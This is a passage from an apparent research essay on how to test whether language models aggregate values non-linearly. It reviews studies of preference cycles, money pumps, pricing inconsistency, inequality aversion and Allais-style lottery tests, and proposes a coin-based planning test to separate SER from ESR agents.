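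Researchers have also exploited language models directly. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chadwick and colleagues showed in 2025 that money pumps work against models with circular preferences. The profit from exploiting a model's beliefs can be small. In *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), bets against GPT-OSS-120B's stock forecasts made an average profit of about 0.2 per cent of the amount staked.

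### Telling a non-linear rule from noise

No published test of language models appears to distinguish non-linear aggregation from noise. Most could not, because they look for preference cycles among outcomes that involve no risk, and an agent that uses the minimum or product rule never has such cycles.

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven models to make repeated choices in four tasks and found cycles that no single ranking with independent random errors could produce. For example, when asked whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. The researchers explain such cycles as a mixture of several consistent rankings. They mention comparison along several dimensions as another possible cause but do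 not test it.

Cycles also appeared in answers to factual questions, which have only one correct order. DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had several rankings of US cities by population, with Denver third in some and 41st in another. Cycles are therefore weak evidence about how a model combines its values.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk et al., 2026) compared two ways of asking six models to price flights, apartments and hotels. If a dollar always has the same value to someone, the difference between what they would pay for each of two items should equal what they would pay to exchange one for the other. The models' answers were often far apart. Some of the discrepancy could reflect a non-linear trade-off between money and quality, because the two amounts need not match when the value of a dollar varies.

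*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a preference for balance. Most models favoured equal splits when dividing money between themselves and someone else, and their estimated aversion to inequality was stronger than is typical of people. Changes in wording shifted their choices towards larger payoffs. But these choices involved no chance, so they cannot show whether a model averages over possible outcomes before scoring them.

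Testing for SER requires lotteries. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) checked whether mixing the same third lottery into two options reversed a model's choice, but it told the models to maximise money. A reversal under that instruction suggests that the model failed to follow it correctly, and gives little evidence about the model's own preferences.

Random errors in choice can also look like a violation of independence. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility but makes such errors, so it picks the better of two lotteries 84 per cent of the time. If each lottery has only a one-in-four chance of being played, the difference in expected utility between them shrinks to a quarter of its size, and the agent picks the better one only about 60 per cent of the time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) shows that errors of this kind bias a common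 test of independence. But they cannot make the agent choose the worse lottery more often than the better one, so a reversal of the majority choice would be better evidence of a violation. Even then, according to *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), the Allais pattern alone does not show which axiom has failed.

A sharper test could use the outcomes (4, 4), (9, 1) and (1, 9). A model would say in advance which of the first two it will take if a coin lands heads, then choose again after hearing that it did. An SER agent with the minimum or product rule plans to take (9, 1) if tails gives (1, 9), but (4, 4) if tails gives (9, 1). An ESR agent with either rule plans to take (4, 4) in both cases. The plan of an agent with fixed weights also doesn't depend on what tails gives.

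The second choice would show whether the model keeps to its plan. A model might also abandon a plan because it lost track of it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) studies this with a task in which an agent can take a reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. The coin test would distinguish this from re-planning, because a model that lost track would abandon both plans about equally often, while an SER agent that re-plans would abandon only the plan to take (9, 1).
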